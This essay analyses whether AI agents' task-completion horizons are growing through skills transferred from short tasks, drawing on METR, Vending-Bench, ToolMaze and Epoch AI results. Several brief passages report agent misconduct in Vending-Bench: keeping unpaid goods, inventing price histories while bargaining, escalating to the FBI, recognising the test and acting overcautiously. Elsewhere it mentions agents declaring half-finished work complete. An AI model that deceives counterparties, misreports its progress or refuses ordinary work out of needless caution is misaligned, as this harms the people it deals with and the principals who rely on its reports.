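The rise in abandonment as a share of failures is also hard to interpret, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. Suppose an older agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, abandoning 15 of them, while a newer agent fails 30 and also abandons 15. Abandonment rises from 25% to 50% of failures, about the same change as in METR's table, even though both agents abandon the same number of tasks. METR's label also covers answers the agent submitted without checking, so it mixes a lack of persistence with a lack of self-checking.

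A test on only a handful of issues from METR's own code offers some support for the idea that shared skills matter more than knowledge. Human contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques that the code used. The models, including o1, knew them but had trouble with the amount of context that a real project requires.

### Self-checking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) not only read transcripts but also changed how models behaved. They studied four behaviors: verifying results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

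Gandhi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. Before this training, Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on example solutions that showed the habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This copy of Llama did at least as well as Qwen.

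Examples with wrong answers helped as much as examples with correct ones. Filler text of the same length did not help, and left Llama at about 30% to 35%. The improvement therefore came from the habits in the examples rather than from correct answers or extra length.

This is good evidence that checking and backtracking help a model learn. But the experiment does not test longer tasks, and checking is unusually easy in Countdown because one calculation shows whether the answer matches the target. Kwa and colleagues found that agents often couldn't tell whether their work was correct when they had no unit tests or other easy way to check it. In two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to their length, they had to work out a hidden function, and every probe counted against them. An agent could keep its habit of checking on a long project and still have no good way to check its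 work.

When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal-setting and working backwards. This may be because subgoals help little on a puzzle with only a few steps. If so, practice on short tasks could improve self-checking while weakening a planning habit that long tasks need. But subgoal-setting survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking, so the result depends on which habits the examples combine.

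### Recovery and replanning

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find another route when a tool failed. Agents had to answer 830 questions by calling functions from a library of 4,450, and no question took more than three steps. They disabled the first function an agent tried and told the agent to try a different one, and another route always existed.

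Accuracy fell from 71% to 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 61% to 38% for GPT-4o. Much of the difficulty was finding an alternative among thousands of functions. When the prompt listed only the three relevant functions, the failure reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly. Backup plans with more calls were no harder, though all the plans were very short.

Some agents also failed to recognise a dead end. When only useless functions were available, Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying until it ran out of turns, while Llama 3.3 was more likely to stop. Wang and colleagues tested older models, none of them reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

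A newer benchmark, ToolMaze, also includes faults that produce no error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) broke one tool on the agent's path in one of four ways. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong result, such as an out-of-date stock count, and did so either once or every time. The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models that had received a general warning about faulty tools. The last column applies the earlier formula for repaired errors, assuming that every error in a long task is of that kind and that any unrepaired error ruins the task.

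| Fault | Recovery rate | 50% length compared with no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, once | 81% | 5.4 times |
| Error message, every time | 38% | 1.6 times |
| Wrong result, once | 28% | 1.4 times |
| Wrong result, every time | 18% | 1.2 times |

Agents were good at retrying a call after a temporary error, but much worse at replacing a broken tool or noticing a wrong result. The recovery rate also counts cases where an agent sensibly stopped because the task had no other route, so it doesn't only measure how often agents found one. The lengths in the table are only illustrations, but they suggest that an agent could handle error messages well on short tasks and still fail long ones because of errors that produce no message.

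Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when every tool worked. When a tool silently gave one wrong result, it completed 43% with a warning and only 7% without one. The model could often detect and work around the fault, but usually didn't look for it unless warned. The small models in the table workflows also failed to apply a skill they had.

Recovery also improved more slowly with model size than ordinary performance did. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in success with working tools, but only 5 points in recovery. Wang and colleagues likewise found that larger models were more accurate but no more resilient. In METR's comparison, however, o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4. These results are compatible if recovery depends more on how developers train a model than on its size. Six models from different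 families are too few to estimate reliably how fast recovery improves with size.

ToolMaze provides little evidence about the effect of task length. The shortest solution to each task takes 5 to 15 calls. Recovery got worse on the most complex tasks, but these had more branches and possible routes as well as being about twice as long as the simple ones. The scores may also be slightly inaccurate. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that when a model wrote several calls at once, the ToolMaze program ran only the first but kept them all in the history. The model could then continue as if all of them had run.

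Early stopping is still a problem in coding agents. In *Wink* (2026), four researchers read and labelled attempts in which agents had run into trouble. Among the attempts that never recovered, 22% ended because the agent stopped too soon, 19% because of faults in the coding environment or tools, 11% because of difficult conflicts between versions of the code, and 11% because the agent misjudged its own state. A better retry strategy would not help much with most of these problems.

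### Tool use

Tool use is the clearest case of a skill that once held agents back but largely no longer does. GPT-3 often couldn't write a command in the required format, even after a reminder. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by sending each line as a separate command, while o1-preview edited files without trouble. Once an agent can call its tools correctly almost every time, further practice adds little. Better tool use therefore looks more like a one-time gain than something that makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last.

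Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to pick the right tool more often when it had more to choose from. Wang and colleagues gave it the same questions with between 3 and 81 functions listed in the prompt. With 3 functions, it failed about 70 times because it never used the right one and about 110 times because it couldn't make the right one work. With 81, it failed about 280 times for the first reason and about 150 times for the second. Long projects usually involve more files, functions and services than short exercises, so an agent that uses a few tools well may still choose badly among many.

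Agents also tend to act before looking for information. In METR's tests, they typically guessed how to call a web service and read its documentation only after an error. When they had to open a file in an unknown encoding, they tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command for identifying a file's encoding. These failures occur in short tasks too, but on a long task a wrong guess can do more damage if later work builds on it.

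Tool calls can fail because the agent misuses a tool or because the tool or service itself fails. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classified failure records from research papers and the code-hosting site GitHub, and found 189 cases of tool misuse by agents and 326 in which an outside tool or service failed. These counts don't measure how common each problem is, because people choose which failures to report. Anyone who labels transcripts still has to separate the two, because better tool skills can't prevent an outage, although better recovery skills might help an agent work around one.

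### Planning and coherence over long runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep doing simple tasks over a long run, which could last 2,000 messages. An agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a second agent when to fill the machine. An Andon Labs slide on the AI Engineer conference site (2026) gives 2,000 turns for the current version of the benchmark and 175 or fewer for the other agent benchmarks it lists.

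Each model attempted the task five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Most of these failures started when the agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. The second agent then reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. The first agent could have waited a few hours, but it usually tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

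A full context window doesn't explain most of the failures. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and any notes it looked up. If losing older messages had caused the failures, sales should have stopped soon after the window filled. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 more days, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one.

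Memory may still have played a part for some models. Three of the nine, all versions of Gemini, stopped selling within a week of filling their memory. The correlation also uses one average per model, which can hide a link within individual runs.

Newer models do much better. Andon Labs, which created the test, now uses a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 in cash and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, but Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, or four times the best of these results, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

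An agent can earn a higher balance without planning better. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Low scores can also have causes other than poor coherence. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised the test and recalled details of the sales model from the published paper. When a supplier went out of business, it treated this as a possible trap. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Fable 5.2 is among the strongest models on many other tests, so its result probably reflects excessive caution more than an inability to run a simple business.

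The simulated year also takes a person much less than a year of work. The person in the original test got through 67 simulated days in five hours, and at that speed a year would take about 27 hours. Vending-Bench therefore tests coherence over a few working days of many similar decisions, rather than the planning that a year-long project requires.

### Demands that short tasks rarely make

Some failures rarely appear in short tasks. Chen and colleagues mention agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare half-finished work complete or drift from the original goal. It matters whether these failures come from missing skills or from familiar skills that long tasks use more often.

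Keeping track of what is finished seems to be mostly the same skill in long tasks as in short ones, used more often. The delivery mistake in Vending-Bench involves only two facts, an expected date and an empty stockroom, so researchers could test for it with a single question. An agent that judges 99% of deliveries correctly has a 5% chance of making at least one mistake in 5 deliveries and a 63% chance in 100, so a short test would usually miss the weakness.

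Even basic skills can fail this way. After more than 750 messages in its worst run, o3-mini began to write that it was moving to the next day instead of calling the tool that advances the day. It made no valid tool call in about 1,300 further messages. A short test of tool use would have missed the problem, because the model had been using the tool for months of simulated time before it stopped.

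Keeping notes is closer to a new skill. On a short task, the whole history stays in the context window, so an agent doesn't need notes. On a long task, it has to write notes that it can understand without the rest of the history, and it has to remember that they exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in Vending-Bench but never looked them up, although writing them may have helped it think. The person who took the test wrote down the email addresses and account numbers they would need again.

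An ordinary ten-minute exercise would not teach this skill, but developers can teach it on short tasks by deliberately removing the history, as in MEM1's training. However, the questions in that training did not depend on one another.

Noticing that an early decision was wrong is the strongest candidate for a skill that is new in long tasks. Backtracking in Countdown is a small version of it, but the agent learns within a few lines that an approach has failed. In a long project, the agent may see only a symptom that appears much later and has many possible causes. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the vending machine's location and began looking into permits for a new location. Sales were actually poor because it hadn't understood how to stock the machine.

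The agent also has to decide whether changing course is worth the extra work. If it picks the wrong database on the first day, replacing it might take an hour that day, but three months into the project it might take two weeks. Trying another approach works well in a short puzzle but could be the wrong decision late in a long project. Agents could practise such decisions in short exercises taken from the middle of long projects.

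Some of the skills that long tasks demand therefore seem to be ones that short tasks also use, only less heavily, and others can be turned into short exercises. This makes transfer to long tasks more plausible when training targets these skills than when it uses ordinary short tasks. A developer who trained agents only on typical ten-minute jobs would probably leave out keeping notes and revising old decisions, even if both could be taught without attempts that last months.

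### Why transcripts don't establish transfer

Transcripts show which behaviours and outcomes occur together, but not which training produced them. As with higher benchmark scores, better recovery from errors on both short and long tasks could come from transfer or from direct training on long tasks.

A behaviour that appears in successful attempts may not have caused the success. An agent that understands a task well may check its work more because it knows what to check, so training a weaker agent to check as often might achieve little. Backtracking can also look harmful even when it isn't, because an agent that keeps failing at a hard task may backtrack many times.

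Failure labels also differ between studies. METR blamed planning only when a plan was unworkable on its own merits or used unsuitable tools, and found this in 6 of o1's 32 failures. The 57% in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* covers a much broader category, which includes misjudging the state of a task, so one can't conclude from the two figures that planning matters more in newer agents or on longer tasks. A failure with a single label can also have several causes, as when an agent misreads an email, makes a bad plan and then gives up.

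Controlled changes avoid some of these problems. ToolMaze exposes every model to the same faults, and *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* gave two trained versions of one model the same wrong call. Gandhi and colleagues changed a model's habits before training and compared the results. Researchers could also use this design to test transfer by teaching one copy of a model these habits on short tasks, then comparing it on much longer tasks with a copy that had practised without them. Transcripts could then show whether the first copy did better because it caught errors that the other missed.

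## What benchmark data say about the difficulty of each doubling

Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, but the dates alone don't show whether doublings became easier. METR's results also show how much harder tasks become for AIs as task length increases, which is more direct evidence.

### Measured doubling times

METR's original suite of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR reported them:

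| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The 197-day figure reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

Part of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it has timed humans on only five of those 31. On the new suite, the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The same two models, released 21 months apart, are therefore four doublings apart on the old suite, or one every 5.2 months, and nearly six apart on the new suite, or one every 3.6 months. This example is extreme because these models had the largest downward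 and upward revisions.

METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR separates from tasks that need judgment.

The new horizons don't simply continue the old series. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. Reaching 27 hours a year later takes 2.3 doublings, or one every five months, which is slower than the trend METR reports. Perhaps older models would score lower on the harder tasks, as GPT-4 did after the previous change.

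These figures look more like a single increase in speed around 2024 than a continuing acceleration. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, as Kokotajlo expected, five doublings (about the number from 1 hour to 27 hours) would cut the doubling time from 89 days to 53, about half of what METR measured in November. But the 89-day figure is based on few models, and the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

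One new model's result can't establish how difficult each doubling is. As Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. At that rate, the horizon would double every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could have been almost nothing or nearly four doublings. Opus 4.6 could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, which left too few hard ones to measure its horizon more precisely.

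### How task difficulty rises with human time

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. One can write its success curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.4 when p is 80%. The AI's ability is α, and every doubling of human time subtracts β.

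In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), which is the same for every AI. The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces that can rise at any rate or stay flat, but can't fall. If difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling, the fitted curve will be straight.

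Their fuller model uses item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the same answers. In this model, the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each task's difficulty has three parts: the typical difficulty of tasks that take humans the same time, a shift shared with similar tasks, and a deviation of its own. An AI's log-odds of success on a task are its ability minus β times the task's difficulty.

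Repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, an AI's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but in METR's data this happens 83% of the time. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks, so the model gives them less weight.

To check the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both the simple spline and the fuller model predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the curve is far from straight. The curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere.

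The horizon's doubling time can change a lot even when ability grows at a constant rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose typical difficulty is 4 points for 3-minute tasks, 4.5 for 30-minute tasks and 7.5 for 5-hour tasks, and AIs gain one point of ability every four months. The horizon then takes two months to grow from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, and another year to reach 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, or about 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time rises from 0.6 months to 3.6 months.

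If Kokotajlo is right that longer tasks add fewer and fewer new skills, each doubling of task length should add less difficulty than the last. In the benchmark data, the doublings that add the least difficulty are instead among tasks shorter than 30 minutes. From 30 minutes to 30 hours, each doubling adds a larger and roughly constant amount. An AI therefore needs about the same gain in ability to go from 8 hours to 16 as from one hour to two.

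This is some evidence, though not strong, against doublings getting easier in the range METR can measure. The long-task end of the curve depends on a few dozen tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates, and a spline with only a few pieces could miss a gentle flattening. Lifland expects substantial acceleration only at task lengths of weeks to months, which are beyond the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve stays straight for longer tasks, and suggest it could have further flat or steep stretches.

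The early flat stretch may come from how METR assembled its tasks rather than from anything general about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. METR took its shortest tasks from a set written for the purpose and most of the others from an existing collection. If the existing collection's tasks of a few minutes are unusually hard for their length, the curve would flatten around the task length where the two sets meet. Fitting the curve to each set separately could test this.

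### Ability, horizons and effort

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' abilities directly and found that, after rescaling, these almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own horizons, which take the flat stretch into account, matched METR's less closely. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability, even though its vertical axis is in minutes and hours.

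On METR's chart, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about the same gain in ability before and after 2024. Doublings have come faster since 2024 because ability has risen faster, not because each doubling required a smaller gain.

Transfer could still have contributed, because ability measures how likely an AI is to succeed, not how much effort went into training it. A gain of one point might take a developer ten times as much effort for one model as for the next. If skills learned on short tasks made later training take less effort, ability would rise faster for the same effort, and the difficulty curve would stay straight. The curve can be evidence against the idea that longer tasks add fewer new difficulties, but it can't rule out that learning them took less effort.

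A one-point gain in ability also doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where every degree is an equal step. One point on a log-odds scale raises an AI's success rate from 50% to 73% on one task or from 95% to 98% on another, and nobody has shown that these are equally large advances. On this view, whether progress is exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. Measuring d against effective compute avoids part of the problem, since compute has a natural unit, but the doublings themselves are still measured on METR's particular scale.

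### Growth curves that fit the same data

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argued in February 2026 that the measured horizons fit several growth curves with very different futures. A calculation shows how this can happen. Both columns below describe a horizon that doubles seven times in 30 months, which is roughly METR's record from 2023 to late 2025:

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
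|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 months | 5.8 months |
| Seventh doubling | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Growth over the 30 months | 128 times | 128 times |
| Growth in the next year | 7 times | 43 times |
| Growth in the next two years | 48 times | about 770,000 times |

The two curves are hard to tell apart because they never differ by more than a factor of 1.6 during the 30 months, and each model's estimate is about that uncertain. METR's estimate for OpenAI's o3, for example, was 121 minutes, with an interval from 74 to 201, which is about a factor of 1.6 in each direction. The Time Horizon 1.1 trend is also based on only 11 models, the ones that led the field when they came out.

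Another year of data should distinguish the two curves much better. The horizon grew about fivefold from Opus 4.5 to the best public model in METR's November update, which is close to the sevenfold growth in the constant column and far below the 43-fold growth on the faster curve. The faster curve would fit only if the new tasks understated growth by a factor of eight. Milder acceleration is harder to rule out, especially since METR finds the strongest models increasingly hard to measure.

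Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task might succeed 95% of the time on an easier one and only 45% of the time on an equally atypical hard one. Those two rates average 70%, so variation in difficulty lowers the average success rate. However, a curve fitted directly to successes and failures already reflects some of this variation, and METR's corrections for noise in the human times might raise 80% horizons instead. Dividing every horizon by ten would leave the doubling time unchanged, and Moss estimates that it would move forecasts by no more than about a year.

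*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Much of that difference can come from the measure itself. Humans also fail more often on longer tasks. If αₕ and βₕ describe the human success curve as α and β describe the AI's, the two curves cross where

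log₂ t = (α − αₕ) / (β − βₕ)

whereas the AI's 50% horizon is at log₂ t = α / β. The same rise in α moves the crossing point further, because the divisor is smaller. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI's, the crossing point doubles 3.6 times as fast, which is the reported ratio, without any acceleration in ability.

The crossing point would accelerate if the AI's curve became less steep, and would approach infinity as the two slopes became equal. In a discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's author defends this hyperbolic growth on theoretical and statistical grounds, while a commenter expects horizons to grow exponentially until the last few doublings. The author accepts that METR's horizons, which use a fixed success rate, are probably growing exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian's results give little support to a change in slope so far,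 since a model with one slope for all AIs predicts their successes better than a model with a separate slope for each.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human completion times change the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. This is why ErnestScribbler found that doubling times were much more stable than horizons.

When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, horizons rose by 28–47%, or about half a doubling. Including uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

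METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, an error that could matter more but that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. If engineers who are twice as fast as the others timed the eight-hour tasks, an ordinary engineer would need 16 hours for them. An AI that progressed from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in a year would then have doubled its time horizon four times rather than three, or every three months instead of every four. If the testers' advantage grew with task length, real growth would be faster than METR's trend.

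Random errors in the human task times affect the newest models' horizons most. Some tasks are among the longest in the suite only because their human times were overestimated by chance, and an AI that solves them gets too much credit. According to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, correcting for this might shorten the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If older horizons stayed the same, a 30% reduction in the newest ones would remove half a doubling from the end of the trend, where acceleration would show.

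Technical choices in the fit can have a similar effect. METR made a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. It reports in the same note that correcting the mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less. Although none of these errors is large compared with the growth since 2019, several are large compared with the small difference between an exponential curve and a slightly faster one.

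### Horizons without written reasoning

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers can also make them answer immediately, so that all the reasoning happens inside the network. Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* summarises a LessWrong analysis of time horizons measured without written reasoning. Rough estimates put these horizons at about three minutes, doubling about once a year.

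A horizon of 27 hours is 540 times as long as one of 3 minutes, or about nine doublings. If the horizon for work done over many steps doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon for immediate answers doubles every 12, the ratio between them doubles about every five months. Most of the growth would then come from what models do over many steps, such as working through a problem, using tools and correcting mistakes. Better knowledge and quicker insight would be unlikely to explain it, because they should improve immediate answers too, and those have improved slowly.

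This is consistent with the second link of the claim, that success on longer tasks depends on shared skills, not knowledge. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version in their running-total test.

But the two horizons come from different kinds of task. A model can solve a short puzzle with an immediate answer, whereas METR's tasks require it to edit files and run programs, which it can't do in a single answer. Part of the factor of 540 therefore comes from the difference between the tests. Writing also gives a model more computation and somewhere to store intermediate results. Similarly, a person who can't multiply two six-digit numbers without paper may lack working memory rather than planning skill.

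A fairer comparison would give one model the same questions with different limits on how much it could write. If accuracy kept rising with the limit on long problems but stayed flat on short ones, the extra steps would explain the improvement. Repeating the test with successive models would show whether newer ones make better use of the same number of steps, which is closer to a skill than having more steps.

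Even a clear result would not show whether the models learned to use those steps from short tasks. A gap that doubles every five months shows where the growth comes from, but its growth is exponential, so it doesn't show that the next doubling will be easier than the last.

### Competing causes of faster growth

The doubling time depends on two quantities:

doubling time = effort needed per doubling ÷ effort added per month

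If a doubling needs 70 units of effort and developers add 10 units a month, the doubling takes seven months. The doubling time falls to 3.5 months if developers add 20 units a month, or if a doubling needs only 35 units. Horizons grow at the same rate in both cases, but doublings have become easier only in the second.

Growing investment in compute works through the second quantity, and so does a new training method at first. Reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. If its share rises from 1% to 50% while compute for earlier training stays the same, the compute for reinforcement learning grows about a hundredfold but the total doubles. Progress can be very fast while this share is rising. Afterwards, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total, and progress should slow unless something else replaces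 it.

The results for 2025 suggest that this change sped up growth but did not produce a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was between two and four hours. ryan_greenblatt estimates that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

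Progress also sped up on benchmarks that don't measure task length. The research group Epoch AI uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025, it found that the best scores on the index had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. If transfer to longer tasks were the main cause of faster growth, the speed-up would probably be concentrated in long tasks. A similar speed-up on a broad index points to more general causes, such as compute and reasoning training. It doesn't rule out transfer, since self-checking can also help with exam questions.

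AI systems may also be speeding up the research itself. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

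METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the increase is simply divided in that proportion, a rise in the rate from 1 to 2 would include 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from everything else, including any benefit from transfer. Transfer would then explain little of Anthropic's recent acceleration. However, the estimate is a judgement that outsiders can't check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

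Help from AI can make horizons grow faster than exponentially in calendar time even if every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each generation of models lets a company do 20% more research per month than the last, a doubling that took six months takes five with the next generation and 4.2 with the one after. d is 1 throughout if effort is measured by the amount of research done.

The index allows a rough check on whether doublings have become easier. On Time Horizon 1.1, horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards. If the index has since risen 1.4 times as fast across all developers, and each doubling still takes the same rise in the index, horizons should now double every 64 days. METR's November figure is 110 days. Taken literally, these figures imply that each doubling now requires about 1.7 times as large a rise in the index as before, whereas the claim predicts a smaller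 rise. The periods and tasks don't match, so the factor of 1.7 could be badly wrong, but the comparison gives no sign that doublings have become easier.

Estimating d properly would require the effective compute used for several successive models from one developer, and their horizons on the same tasks. Three models, each with twice the horizon of the one before, would be enough. Developers rarely publish these figures, so forecasters have to choose d largely by judgement.

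## Long real-world work and tasks without quick feedback

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks that software can grade. In many of them, the agent also gets feedback as it works, because a failed test or an error message shows within seconds that something is wrong. Much long work lacks such grading or quick feedback. A researcher who picks a poor question may not find out for months, and no program can check whether a strategy memo is good.

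Without quick feedback, developers have no automatic grader for reinforcement learning, and the agent has to judge its own work on the job. The second problem alone could shorten a horizon a great deal. By the earlier formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and uses a test suite to catch and repair 95% of its errors has a 50% chance of getting through 1,386 steps. If the same agent catches and repairs only half its errors without the tests, that falls to 138 steps.

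### METR's judgment tasks

METR listed several ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work. Software scores every attempt, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom do much harm, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". As Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, none of the models in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The messier tasks may also have been longer, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of messiness. The models tested are also now old.

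In November 2026 METR added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, but Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably, a design can be above this bar without being good enough for METR to use.

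Evaluation design is a good example of work with slow feedback. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, and its designer may not notice until after testing several models.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Scoring an argument can be quick, so a model that does it badly probably hasn't lost track of a plan or run out of memory. At least part of their weakness in judgment therefore seems to have little to do with task length, and practice on longer software projects might not fix it. But developers could train this kind of judgment on short tasks if they had enough reliable human scores.

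On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody can say how fast, because there are few such tasks and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on this kind of work to stay hard to establish.

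### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades the results by hand against a rubric of what an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could give the job to the model.

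*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, which tested six models, including the successors to those two. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

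The employee standard is strict, because one serious fault is enough for an editor to send work back. If a model met each of a rubric's 20 items 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts. A high average can also come from the easier items. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

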